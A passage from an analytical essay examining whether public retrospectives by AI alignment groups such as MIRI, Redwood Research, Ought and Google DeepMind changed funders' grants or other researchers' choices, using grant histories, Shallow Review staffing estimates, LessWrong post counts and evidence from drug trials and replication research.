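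DeepMind's post rates as a mention. Bau said he gave a talk because of it, but the talk argued for more curiosity-driven science. No group has publicly named the post as a reason for adopting pragmatic interpretability, and Lindsey didn't mention it among the reasons for Anthropic's change. The best-documented influence between the two companies went from Anthropic to DeepMind. The DeepMind team said that Lindsey and Marks had made some of its points earlier and had influenced its thinking, though it learned from their research and conversation rather than from a retrospective.

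## What funders said and did after retrospectives

Company teams like those at Google DeepMind and Anthropic can change direction without asking an outside donor. Nonprofits depend more on donors, so a retrospective might affect their research by changing how much money they get. MIRI, Redwood Research and Ought all relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025. There is no known case in which it named a retrospective as its reason for a grant to any of them. Its main grants were:

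| Group and turning point | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (report of December 2020) | $500,000 (2016); $3.75 million over three years (2017); $2.65 million over two years (2019); $7.7 million over two years (2020) | None known |
| Redwood (report of September 2022) | $9.42 million in four grants (2021); $10.7 million over 18 months (August 2022) | $5.3 million; later $1.1 million for work with outside researchers |
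| Ought (end of its human experiments, late 2019) | $525,000 (2018); $1 million over two years (November 2019) | $1.59 million (January 2020) |

Judging only by timing, which is not enough to support firm conclusions, MIRI's report seems to have ended funders' support for MIRI, Redwood's seems to have reduced support for Redwood, and Ought seems to have gained from stopping its experiments.

### Doubts about MIRI before its report

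In 2016, four years before MIRI's report, Open Philanthropy investigated the institute in unusual depth. It asked for five of MIRI's best recent results, all on agent foundations. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the written work, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

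The advisers concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its reviewed output was roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 because it was unsure of its judgement, wanted the field to try a variety of approaches and thought MIRI deserved credit for describing the alignment problem early. It warned that it probably wouldn't still be renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

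According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy increased its grant to $3.75 million largely because of one very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher. Most of its advisers were still sceptical. Open Philanthropy also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then made several others in the field.

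This is the best-documented case of an assessment changing how much funding any of the three groups received, and the assessment was private. MIRI had also presented logical induction to Dewey and Christiano in person while it was still confidential. A funder with this kind of access can change its mind long before a group publishes anything.

The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had ever received. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that it had set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee. Outsiders can't tell what persuaded any particular member. The committee could have known that the research was going badly, because MIRI had said in December 2019 that it was disappointed with the concrete results of its 2017 research directions, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) dates the grant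 to February 2020.

Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, lists only $6.24 million of this grant. MIRI (2020) explains that the rest was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, and that other funders replaced him when Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him.

### MIRI's income afterwards

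MIRI published its retrospective about halfway through its two-year grant from Open Philanthropy, which may therefore have had no funding decision to make for another year. Open Philanthropy had provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI received in 2020.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had also just awarded MIRI more money. MIRI announced this in the retrospective itself, so SFF can't have been responding to the published version. MIRI gave the amount as $563,000, while SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $543,000 from Jaan Tallinn. MIRI decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter and to wait until it had firmer plans to present to donors. Any donations it lost by waiting were due to having no plan, so it would have lost them even if it had kept quiet about the failure.

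Five months later, MIRI received far more than a fundraiser would have brought in. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4 million from Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The announcement doesn't give either donor's reasons. Both had given MIRI about $1 million or more before the retrospective, and both made these donations in cryptocurrency. MIRI has since observed that cryptocurrency donors gave generously in boom years, and the boom is a much more likely explanation for these donations than admiration for MIRI's honesty.

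Open Philanthropy does not appear to have made another grant to MIRI. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) — Total Funding Raised*, an unofficial estimate that the site labels unverifiable, dates all of Open Philanthropy's support to between 2016 and 2020. The retrospective might have been the reason, or MIRI may have stopped asking because the anonymous investor's gift allowed it to spend $2.5 million a year until 2024 and another $5.6 million in 2025. At the end of 2024, MIRI still had just over two years of reserves and dropped plans for a fundraiser. It had also moved from research to communications and policy, which a funder would have judged differently regardless of the retrospective.

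When MIRI finally held a fundraiser in December 2025, about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and SFF added $1.6 million in matching funds, well short of the $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million.

Moskovitz is also one of Coefficient Giving's two main backers, so the lack of recent Coefficient grants doesn't mean that the people behind it had given up on MIRI. His gift came after MIRI had made warning the public its main work, so it isn't evidence that his confidence in agent foundations had changed.

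### Redwood's smaller grant

Redwood's $10.7 million grant was for 18 months, or about $7.1 million a year. After the retrospective, Open Philanthropy made its next general grant to Redwood, for $5.3 million. That would have lasted about nine months at the earlier rate, so it was a cut in yearly funding only if it had to last longer than that.

Even if Open Philanthropy did cut Redwood's funding, it was giving less to many groups at the time. In late 2022 it announced a pause on most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and effective altruism community building, in a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces. It lifted the pause once it had decided on a new standard for grants. Redwood would have faced that standard regardless of what it wrote about adversarial training.

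Open Philanthropy also knew about the disappointing results early. Holden Karnofsky, its co-chief executive, commented on a draft of the retrospective, and Filan's interview with the project's leader came out on 21 August 2022, the same month as the $10.7 million grant. The paper with the error rates had come out even earlier. Open Philanthropy may therefore have agreed to its largest single grant to Redwood knowing that the project had fallen short. Comparing only the grants made before and after September would put this decision in the wrong group.

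Open Philanthropy kept supporting Redwood. Good Ventures lists another $1.1 million for Redwood to work with outside researchers on projects related to the 2025 request for proposals. By then Redwood was best known for its research on control, which Open Philanthropy ranked among its favourite topics. That is enough to explain the grant without assuming that Open Philanthropy was rewarding Redwood's candour.

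No published reason for these grants refers to the retrospective, so they don't amount even to a mention.

### Ought and grants for general support

Ought's funding is even harder to connect to its results. Open Philanthropy first supported it in 2018, when Ought was new. That grant and a separate one from Christiano were meant to pay for up to three new staff and keep the work going for one to three years. Two smaller funders also supported Ought. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists $50,000 for Ought, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists $100,000.

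Open Philanthropy made its two largest grants to Ought in November 2019 and January 2020, one before and one after the human experiments ended. Its *Ought — General Support (2020)* still describes Ought as researching factored cognition. As with MIRI, it says that the pros and cons had not changed much and that the committee had set the amount.

Both grants were for general support, so Ought could spend the money as it thought best. It didn't need Open Philanthropy's approval to stop the experiments and begin building Elicit. Most of the grants to MIRI and Redwood worked the same way. A funder that gives general support is relying on a group's people and judgement, so a steady series of grants doesn't establish that it agreed with each change in the group's research.

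Ought's change also affected where its staff could look for money. Longterm Wiki lists $358,000 in general support for Elicit in January 2023. Later that year Elicit became a separate company with its own funding. A count of Ought's charitable grants would leave out the new company's funding and suggest that support had ended. No funder is known to have been influenced by the brief explanation Andreas Stuhlmüller gave in 2022 for moving on from the experiments.

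### The ranking in the 2025 request

Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for technical safety proposals is more informative, because it covers research areas instead of organisations and gives some reasons. Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund eight of the 21 areas and set a high bar for three others. It advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid those three.

The starred areas included control, ways of making models fail, alternatives to adversarial training, and practical uses of interpretability. The areas marked with daggers were more transparent kinds of AI model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI (including foundational research on agency), and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence.

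In its guide to the request, Open Philanthropy wrote that the first two topics had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to" their tractability. It added that progress on agency had been extremely difficult and disconnected from real AI systems, and that it might lack the expertise to recognise good proposals. This looks like a judgment on MIRI, which had spent years on agency and then failed to find a transparent alternative to current methods.

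But the guide names no MIRI retrospective, and Open Philanthropy had held much the same opinion since 2016. Its reviewers thought then that agent foundations was moving slowly and would be least useful if deep learning succeeded quickly. By 2025 deep learning had succeeded, and most grantmakers could see that for themselves. MIRI's reports may have made them more confident, but there is no good reason to think the topic would have had a star without the reports.

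Interpretability is a similar case. The request asked for ways to find the concepts inside a model, "with a focus on diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders". The guide listed several faults in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and cited an experiment by Durmus and colleagues in which steering a model with SAE features reduced bias no more than rewriting the prompt did. It required anyone proposing a practical use of interpretability to compare their approach with the strongest methods that don't look inside the model.

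Open Philanthropy's request came out in February 2025, a month before Google DeepMind's retrospective, though a reader who found grants of this kind late that year might credit the retrospective. Open Philanthropy and DeepMind had seen many of the same disappointing results, which makes this a clear example of a common cause.

Open Philanthropy said that its choices were biased towards areas its evaluators knew well. The people the guide cites on the weaknesses of SAEs include Jake Mendel, who moved from Apollo Research to grantmaking at Open Philanthropy. Apollo's researchers had turned away from SAEs before DeepMind did. If Open Philanthropy learned about these weaknesses from Mendel or his former colleagues, it did not need a published retrospective.

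Redwood's retrospective is the one exception, and it barely counts as a stated reason. In the section that recommends the retrospective, Open Philanthropy treated the preference for failures that require competence as desirable but optional, so an applicant who ignored that preference could still get a grant.

A commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* was sad that so little of the ranking concerned building systems that do what their developers intend, and thought the main area that did was alternatives to adversarial training. Open Philanthropy had starred that area although, or perhaps because, adversarial training had disappointed. A retrospective about a failed method can therefore coincide with more money for the problem the method was meant to solve.

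### Other funders and advice for small donors

SFF explains how it sets grant amounts, but not why its advisers value one group more than another. Each adviser, or recommender, estimates how much good every additional dollar would do for each applicant. A recommender who had lost some faith in MIRI might value its first $300,000 as highly as before, but anything beyond that at almost nothing. SFF then runs simulations that combine these estimates with the funders' preferences about whom to trust, and outsiders see only the final grant.

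The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names Oliver Habryka, who later questioned Redwood's results in public, among the six recommenders for the first round after MIRI's report. Beth Barnes, co-author of OpenAI's report on debate, was a recommender in the next round, according to the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Barnes could have applied that project's lessons to any application without citing the report, and nobody outside the process would have known. The recommenders in that round had $9.6 million to allocate and only a few long meetings to discuss it, so they had good reason to rely on what they already knew.

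The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) lists can also mislead anyone counting grants to MIRI. In 2026, SFF lists MIRI as the charity receiving two grants, of $112,000 and $239,000, but both were for AI Impacts, a separate project whose money passes through MIRI. SFF still supported MIRI after the 2020 report, providing the matching funds in 2025. It does not cite any retrospective in its published reasons.

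The Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $50,000 in 2019 and $100,000 in 2020, and it was still paying for related work after the report. Its *May 2021* (2021) includes $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year on alignment research in collaboration with Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI. Hubinger took no part in the vote. The fund has not mentioned a retrospective in what it has published. However, its public explanations might leave out a retrospective that did affect a decision, because the fund lets grantees see what it plans to write about them and sometimes gives anonymously or refers applicants to private donors who needn't report anything.

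Among funders, UK AISI's Alignment Project came closest to giving a retrospective as a reason for its choices, because it pointed applicants to OpenAI's report on debate. This is evidence only about what UK AISI asked for, and there is no public record that it chose one applicant over another because of the report.

Between 2016 and 2020, small donors, who rarely hear anything in private, could use annual reviews of AI safety research. The reviewer read each organisation's papers, compared its output with its budget, and looked at how long its reserves would last. The reviewer also asked organisations about their finances. One Oxford institute replied that it couldn't share the figures but would still appreciate donations. The 2020 edition tagged papers by subject, including agent foundations.

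This method worked best for groups that published their research. For a group like MIRI, which kept most of its work private, donors had to rely much more on the group's own account of its progress. Retrospectives may therefore have mattered more to small donors than to Open Philanthropy, which could commission reviews from eight academics and consult its own technical advisers. This is a guess, because small donors seldom publish their reasons.

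### Whether candour cost anything

The clearest financial reward for openness was part of MIRI's first grant from Open Philanthropy, which was for $500,000. Open Philanthropy thought poorly of MIRI's research, but senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review and let critics examine their work at length. One reason it gave for the grant was that it thought they deserved something for taking part, though it would not have given the full amount for this reason alone. MIRI was being open with a funder, however, and didn't have to announce a failure to anyone else.

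Alignment groups have at least been able to keep raising money after publicly admitting problems with their work. MIRI received its largest grant up to that time soon after saying that it was disappointed, and its largest donation soon after saying that its main project had failed. Redwood kept receiving millions of dollars after admitting that it had overstated its results.

Some evidence suggests that publishing a retrospective can hurt a group, but mostly by damaging its reputation. Redwood's anonymous critics quoted its admission while questioning whether its output justified its grants, and they would have found it much harder to embarrass Redwood if it had stayed silent. But no funder is known to have reduced a grant because of the critics' post or the retrospective, and the smaller grant that followed has other explanations.

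These cases probably make candour look safer than it is. Redwood and MIRI had strong personal connections to their funders and enough money to survive a bad year. A small group with one donor and six months of savings has more to fear from admitting failure and may decide against it. If it closes quietly, it leaves no retrospective or refused grant to study.

Some donors want organisations to be more candid about failed projects. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked which past projects had failed and what they implied about the team's competence, and pointed out that other charities have to answer such questions. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, replied that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though he thought it had been the right bet. He could offer only basic lessons, such as that smaller and clearer projects worked out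 more often.

He also said that MIRI was mainly looking for donors who would fund a range of unusual experiments without a detailed case for each, and that donors who wanted a known result should give less. Early in 2026, two donors gave MIRI a total of $12.9 million, nearly four times what the fundraiser had brought in, so it was under little financial pressure to explain its failures in more detail.

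## How the influence can be measured

One way to measure a retrospective's influence is to count what many people did after it and compare that with what they would probably have done without it. Outsiders can't see what persuaded a grant committee and can rarely see what persuaded a research group. The comparison is harder in alignment than in most sciences because the field is small and researchers often rename or regroup its subjects. In 2023, a researcher named Gavin published the first Shallow Review, an annual list of research in technical AI safety, and complained that the field had "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why".

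### Sorting citations by purpose

The total number of citations is a poor measure of influence, because people cite work they agree with, work they reject and work a reviewer would expect them to know. Sorting citations by purpose is more useful. One can do this by deleting each citation and seeing what else in the text has to change. The citation is only a mention if nothing does, and it is a stated reason for choosing the project if the researchers' explanation of that choice stops making sense.

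Some of the people who cite Google DeepMind's March 2025 post about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are still studying SAEs, and others use it in arguments about the field. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists it among critiques of the method. No one in these sources reports stopping a project because of the post.

Some people may still have stopped working on SAEs because of the post. A researcher who gives up SAEs for linear probes will write papers about probes and cite other work on probes. Citations of the post mostly measure the reaction of people who kept working on SAEs, because they are the most likely to cite it.

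### Searching for announced changes

Announcements reveal some of the people citations miss, and they usually give a date. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists MIRI's agent foundations team in its "Graveyard" of inactive work and notes that some of the team's members still work on alignment elsewhere. The 2025 edition's graveyard includes half of FAIR, Meta's AI research lab.

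These lists don't give reasons. Arb Research, which produces the review, contacted people from most of the research agendas that seemed inactive to ask whether it had missed any of their work. Someone could ask the same people why they stopped and what they had read beforehand.

A search for announcements misses quiet changes of direction and can make abandoned work look active. In the 2023 edition, the only output listed for the small team that Thomas Kwa had belonged to at MIRI is a postmortem. A count of outputs would treat that postmortem as a sign of activity, even though it explains why the team's work had gone badly.

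### Estimates of who works on what

If a retrospective changes what people study, staff numbers should eventually change too. The Shallow Review estimates full-time equivalents (FTEs) for many research areas:

| Area or group | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | No separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering | About 15 and about 20, in two entries | "10+?" | 20–100 |
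| Control | "10?" (Redwood) | 9 (Redwood) | 5–50 |
| Anomaly detection | "2.5?" (Redwood) | 1–10 | No separate entry |
| Debate | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| Conjecture | "11?" | 1–10 | No public output |

Activation engineering includes steering and similar methods. Anomaly detection is the search for signs that a model is working in an unusual way. Conjecture is an AI safety company.

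The estimates are too rough to establish that the number of people working on SAEs rose in the year Google DeepMind turned away from them, although the table's figures suggest it did. Gavin included any agenda he had heard of if at least one person had recently worked on it, and he expected the 2023 list to contain more than ten inaccurate claims. The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. They used only public information and admitted that this made them wrong by an unknown amount.

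The reviewers also reorganised their categories in 2025 and warned that the new ones were specific to that year. They collected about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, partly because the field had grown and partly because they had looked harder. A more thorough search can therefore make an area seem to have grown.

The entry for pragmatic interpretability has further problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates 30–60 FTEs and names ten people, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. In the review's spreadsheet, the entry for "other interpretability" has the same estimate and begins with the same names. Someone may have copied one entry into the other, or the reviewers may have been unable to separate the two groups.

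One of the three outputs listed for pragmatic interpretability is Google DeepMind's December 2025 post calling for it. The entry's description, with its emphasis on proxy tasks, also closely resembles the post. If the reviewers created the category because of the post, the new entry would be evidence that the post influenced how people describe the field. It would not show that anyone had changed projects, since the reviewers would only have moved researchers already doing this work to a new heading.

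A separate 2025 dataset tracks the field's growth by organisation. It lists 70 organisations that have worked on technical AI safety and 645 full-time equivalents (FTEs), of whom 620 were still active. The number of FTEs grew by about 21% a year. One person compiled the dataset by searching for organisations with Google Search and an AI research tool, then visiting their websites and estimating their staff.

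This dataset can show whether the field is growing, but it is almost useless for tracing a retrospective's influence because it assigns each organisation to a single category. It classifies all 40 FTEs it lists for Anthropic as interpretability, although Anthropic does many other kinds of safety research. It classifies all 30 it lists for Google DeepMind as miscellaneous, so the dataset would not have changed if every interpretability researcher there had switched to another subject in March 2025.

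The dataset also records an organisation's research as ending when the organisation closes. It lists ten FTEs in agent foundations at MIRI until 2024 and none afterwards, even though Abram Demski and others carried on elsewhere. A reader pointed out that it counts people at AI safety organisations and misses many others, particularly in universities. Other errors inflate the count. The nonprofit Apart Research appears twice, once with ten FTEs and once with 40.

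Published papers are another way to see what companies are working on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed the safety research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It came out six months before Google DeepMind's retrospective, so repeating the review with the same categories would give a before-and-after comparison. That comparison would be limited because companies choose what to publish, and a paper often comes out long after the decision to start the project.

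### A worked comparison for sparse autoencoders

A simple before-and-after count can't separate the effect of a retrospective from everything else that changed. Economists often deal with this by using a second group that experienced the same general changes but not the event they are studying. If A is the amount of work on SAEs and B is the amount on another interpretability method, the estimate is

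$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

This is called a difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the retrospective, work on both methods would have changed by the same amount.

Activation engineering is a reasonable choice for B, because it also involves a model's internal activity and has an entry in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Shallow Review. For SAEs, the number of listed outputs rose from 17 to 44. For activation engineering, it rose from 12 to 15. These are real counts, and they give

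$$(44 - 17) - (15 - 12) = +24$$

The estimate suggests that SAE research gained 24 outputs relative to activation engineering, but this doesn't show that Google DeepMind's post made SAEs more popular. The 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024, almost four months before the post, and many of its papers describe projects that began even earlier. The 2025 search was also more thorough, and SAEs made up just under 6% of the review's links in both years, so most of their apparent growth could have come from the longer list.

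The staff estimates are even less informative. The figures for SAEs are consistent with any change from 0 to +90 FTEs. If "10+?" for activation engineering means 10–50, its staffing could have changed by anything from −30 to +90 FTEs. The effect could then be anywhere from −90 to +120 FTEs.

Forum posts have exact dates, so they can be divided more cleanly. LessWrong's list of posts tagged *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* contains at least 101 from the year before Google DeepMind's announcement on 26 March 2025 and at least 30 from the year after, not counting the announcement itself. That is a fall of about 70%, the opposite direction from the Shallow Review's figures.

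However, the fall began before the announcement:

| Six months from | Posts tagged SAE |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2024 | 59 |
| 26 September 2024 | 42 |
| 26 March 2025 | 18 |
| 26 September 2025 | 12 |

Posting peaked in July 2024, at 17 posts. It then fell by 29% between the first two periods. If it had kept falling at that rate, the year after the announcement would have had about 51 posts. It had 30, so the unexplained drop is about 21 posts instead of 71. Two periods are too few to establish a trend, but the calculation shows how much of an apparent effect an existing decline can explain.

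There is no matching list for activation engineering, so the following figures for it are invented. Suppose posts about it fell from 40 to 20 over the same two years, because interpretability researchers were writing less on LessWrong in general. Then

$$(30 - 101) - (20 - 40) = -51$$

By this comparison, the retrospective would now account for 51 lost posts. But SAEs started with many more posts, so comparing percentages may be fairer. SAE posts fell by 70% and posts in the invented comparison fell by 50%. If both had fallen by 70%, there would be no sign of an effect.

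The choice of B creates another problem, because some researchers who gave up SAEs probably moved to other interpretability methods. Each post written about activation engineering instead of SAEs lowers A by one and raises B by one, so the formula counts the change twice. Linear probes would be an especially poor comparison, because the retrospective reported that they worked better than SAEs and so may have encouraged people to use them. A method that SAE researchers are unlikely to adopt would avoid the double counting, but it might already have been following a different trend.

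Even a perfect comparison would not separate the retrospective's effect from the effects of other news about SAEs at about the same time. Papers by Kantamneni, Wu and their colleagues had already reported similarly disappointing results.

Posts are also an imperfect measure of research. The list includes one about whether language models are conscious, and two with the same title about using SAEs on an image model. It also includes Josh Engels's *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, which counts as activity even though its results were disappointing. Some work may have moved from the forum to academic conferences. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* covers 138 studies, mostly from academic publications between 2024 and 2026. A fall in LessWrong posts could therefore mean that alignment researchers lost interest while other computer scientists took up the method.

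### Surveys and interviews

The surest way to learn about projects that were never started is to ask researchers which ones they seriously considered and dropped in the past two years, and why. In a survey, this question should come before any mention of retrospectives, because respondents who have just seen one on a list may conclude that it influenced them.

A survey could also ask about an invented retrospective to measure how often respondents report an influence that didn't happen. If 15% said that a real retrospective had changed their plans and 5% said the same of the invented one, the 10-point difference would be a better estimate of the real one's influence than the 15%. These percentages are illustrative, as nobody is known to have run such a survey in alignment.

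Interviews allow follow-up questions about who else was present for the decision, whether money had already run out and what the group would have done with another year. They work best soon after a decision, before memories fade. Even Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on SAEs himself, misremembered Google DeepMind's announcement. Interviewers should therefore ask for emails, meeting notes or old grant applications that show what people thought at the time.

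Both methods tend to miss people who have left the field, and they may be the ones whom a discouraging report affected most.

### Forecasts made beforehand

A retrospective can't have influenced opinions recorded before it. *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year* (2024) records several practitioners' views on how the field had changed since September 2023. Neel Nanda said that SAEs had become a very big deal and were promising, but had "yet to conclusively prove themselves". He already knew what sort of evidence was missing six months or more before his team made SAEs a lower priority.

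His colleague Lewis Smith, the retrospective's lead author, had also published doubts, arguing on LessWrong in August 2024 that a strong version of the idea behind SAEs could be wrong. The post scored 235 points, more than any other on the SAE list except one about Anthropic's early results. The retrospective scored 117. Many readers had therefore seen a sceptical argument from the same team more than seven months before the retrospective, and some may have changed their plans then. Gavin had suspected as early as 2023, with low confidence, that this kind of interpretability already had enough people working on it.

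These are opinions rather than forecasts, because nobody attached a probability to an outcome. To get a proper forecast, someone might ask 50 researchers how likely they are to start an SAE project in the next year. If they gave an average of 60% and only 20 started one, there would be ten fewer projects than expected. But the shortfall would reflect everything that surprised them that year, including new models, new jobs and lost funding.

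Forecasts about this field can also be wrong by more than the effect being measured. A 2022 growth model predicted 484 FTEs in technical AI safety for 2025, but the later dataset showed 620.

Researchers could make two forecasts of other groups' research choices, one assuming that a lab publishes a disappointing retrospective and one assuming that it doesn't. But labs publish such reports mainly when their results are bad, so the difference between the forecasts would include the effect of the bad results, which people might have learned about anyway.

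The best method would be an experiment. A lab could send its draft to a randomly chosen half of the groups working on the same subject, then publish it three months later. If the groups with the draft cancelled more projects than the others during those months, the draft would be the most likely reason. Redwood and Google DeepMind have already shown drafts to outsiders, but they chose the readers. The experiment would need groups that don't talk to each other much, which might be hard to find in alignment.

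### Evidence from other sciences

Other fields have enough failures on record for large comparisons. The most relevant is drug development, where *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examined what companies do when a competitor's drug fails. It used a difference-in-differences design to compare projects whose owners had just received such news with projects whose owners had not. Companies reacted most strongly to failures in the same market that used the same technology, after which they were more than twice as likely to end their own project.

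Krieger found a large effect, and he measured decisions instead of citations. The result could easily have been the opposite, because a competitor's failure also leaves more customers for everyone else. His finding suggests that the lesson about the technology usually outweighed the commercial opportunity.

In drug development, closely related projects respond most to a failed trial, and this pattern is the finding most likely to carry over to alignment. A lab training a classifier against human attackers had more to learn from Redwood's report than a lab studying agent foundations did. The size of the effect may not carry over, for two reasons. A failed drug trial is fairly clear evidence about a particular treatment, whereas Redwood and Ought could not tell whether the idea or the execution had failed. A drug company also loses a great deal of money if it ignores a failed trial.

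Even an effect this large would be hard to detect in alignment. Suppose there were 40 similar projects and 10% of them normally ended each year. Four would end in a year without a retrospective, and eight would end if a retrospective doubled the rate. Chance alone would often move either number up or down by two, so one case would give only moderately good evidence. Krieger could combine many failures, but alignment has few retrospectives and no public register of projects.

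Evidence from psychology is less encouraging. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, Paul von Hippel (2022) tracked citations to 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Articles whose findings failed to replicate lost only 5–9% of their citations on average, relative to those whose findings held up, and this effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it.

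In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) examined how favourably articles cited four well-known findings that large replications had strongly contradicted. After the replications, favourable citations declined slightly and unfavourable ones increased slightly, but most articles citing the original study didn't mention the replication. Of those that cited both and still favoured the original, about half explicitly defended it.

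These studies show that a field can keep citing a result long after someone has given a good reason to doubt it, so citations may be an unreliable measure of influence. The comparison with a successful replication is also worth copying in alignment, where disappointing reports could be compared with similarly prominent reports of success to separate the effect of bad news from that of attention. But the failures in psychology were usually reported by people other than the original researchers. A group that admits its own failure may be more persuasive, so citations might fall further after a retrospective.

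*Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2015) measured how more than 1,100 retractions of scientific papers affected neighbouring research. Earlier, unretracted papers on closely related subjects lost 5–10% of their citations compared with similar papers elsewhere, and the loss lasted. New articles and funding in the affected areas also declined. These effects were worse when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct rather than an honest mistake. The researchers thought scientists might be avoiding these areas to protect their reputations, but couldn't rule out that scientists had learned something from the retractions about the quality of the research.

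Retrospectives might affect neighbouring subjects in the same way. For example, bad news about SAEs could have discouraged work on transcoders, which use similar methods. The effect would probably be smaller than after a retraction, because an alignment group that reports a disappointment isn't withdrawing a false result or admitting fraud. A 5–10% drop in LessWrong's 101 SAE posts would be five to ten posts, and the total could vary by about ten through chance.

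### Two lesser-known retrospectives

Studying only famous retrospectives would exaggerate how often retrospectives have any effect, because people remember the famous ones partly for the reactions they got. A less biased method would be to take every agenda in one edition of the Shallow Review, see which were missing from the next, and look for an account of what happened to each missing agenda. Conjecture and EleutherAI are examples of what this method might find.

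Conjecture published *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* in November 2022, reviewing several lines of research. The company then concentrated on systems that would imitate human reasoning, hoping they would be easier to limit and understand. The Shallow Review estimated that about 11 full-time-equivalent staff worked on this in 2023 and between one and ten in 2024. In 2025 it reported no known public technical safety work from Conjecture, though it described the company as probably still active. No other group is known to have changed its plans because of the retrospective.

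Some of Conjecture's earlier research did spread. The oldest post on LessWrong's SAE list is an interim report from December 2022, in which Lee Sharkey and his colleagues at Conjecture tried to separate the concepts in a network with SAEs. In June 2023 other people posted replications of Conjecture's experiments, first in toy models and then in small language models. They were responding to a specific method they could test, which a general review of a company's first eight months doesn't provide.

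EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, reported on mechanistic anomaly detection. This technique records a model's normal internal activity and flags answers the model produces in an unusual way, even if they look fine. EleutherAI's detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task. The 2024 edition of the Shallow Review lists one of EleutherAI's updates among the outputs on this topic.

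By 2025 the reviewers had moved the subject from its own entry into a broader one on heuristic explanations, which try to predict a network's behaviour from an account of how it works. This isn't clearly a response to EleutherAI's results. The people named in the broader entry include Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had long promoted the idea and evidently hadn't abandoned it. ARC had also helped fund the earlier work on anomaly detection, so it probably didn't need a public report to find out how that work was going.

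The 2024 entry named two researchers, Nora Belrose of EleutherAI and Erik Jenner. In 2025 Jenner appears under chain-of-thought monitoring and in the list of safety researchers at Google DeepMind. He might have changed subjects because anomaly detection was disappointing or because he had changed jobs. Only he could say which, and nobody appears to have asked him publicly.
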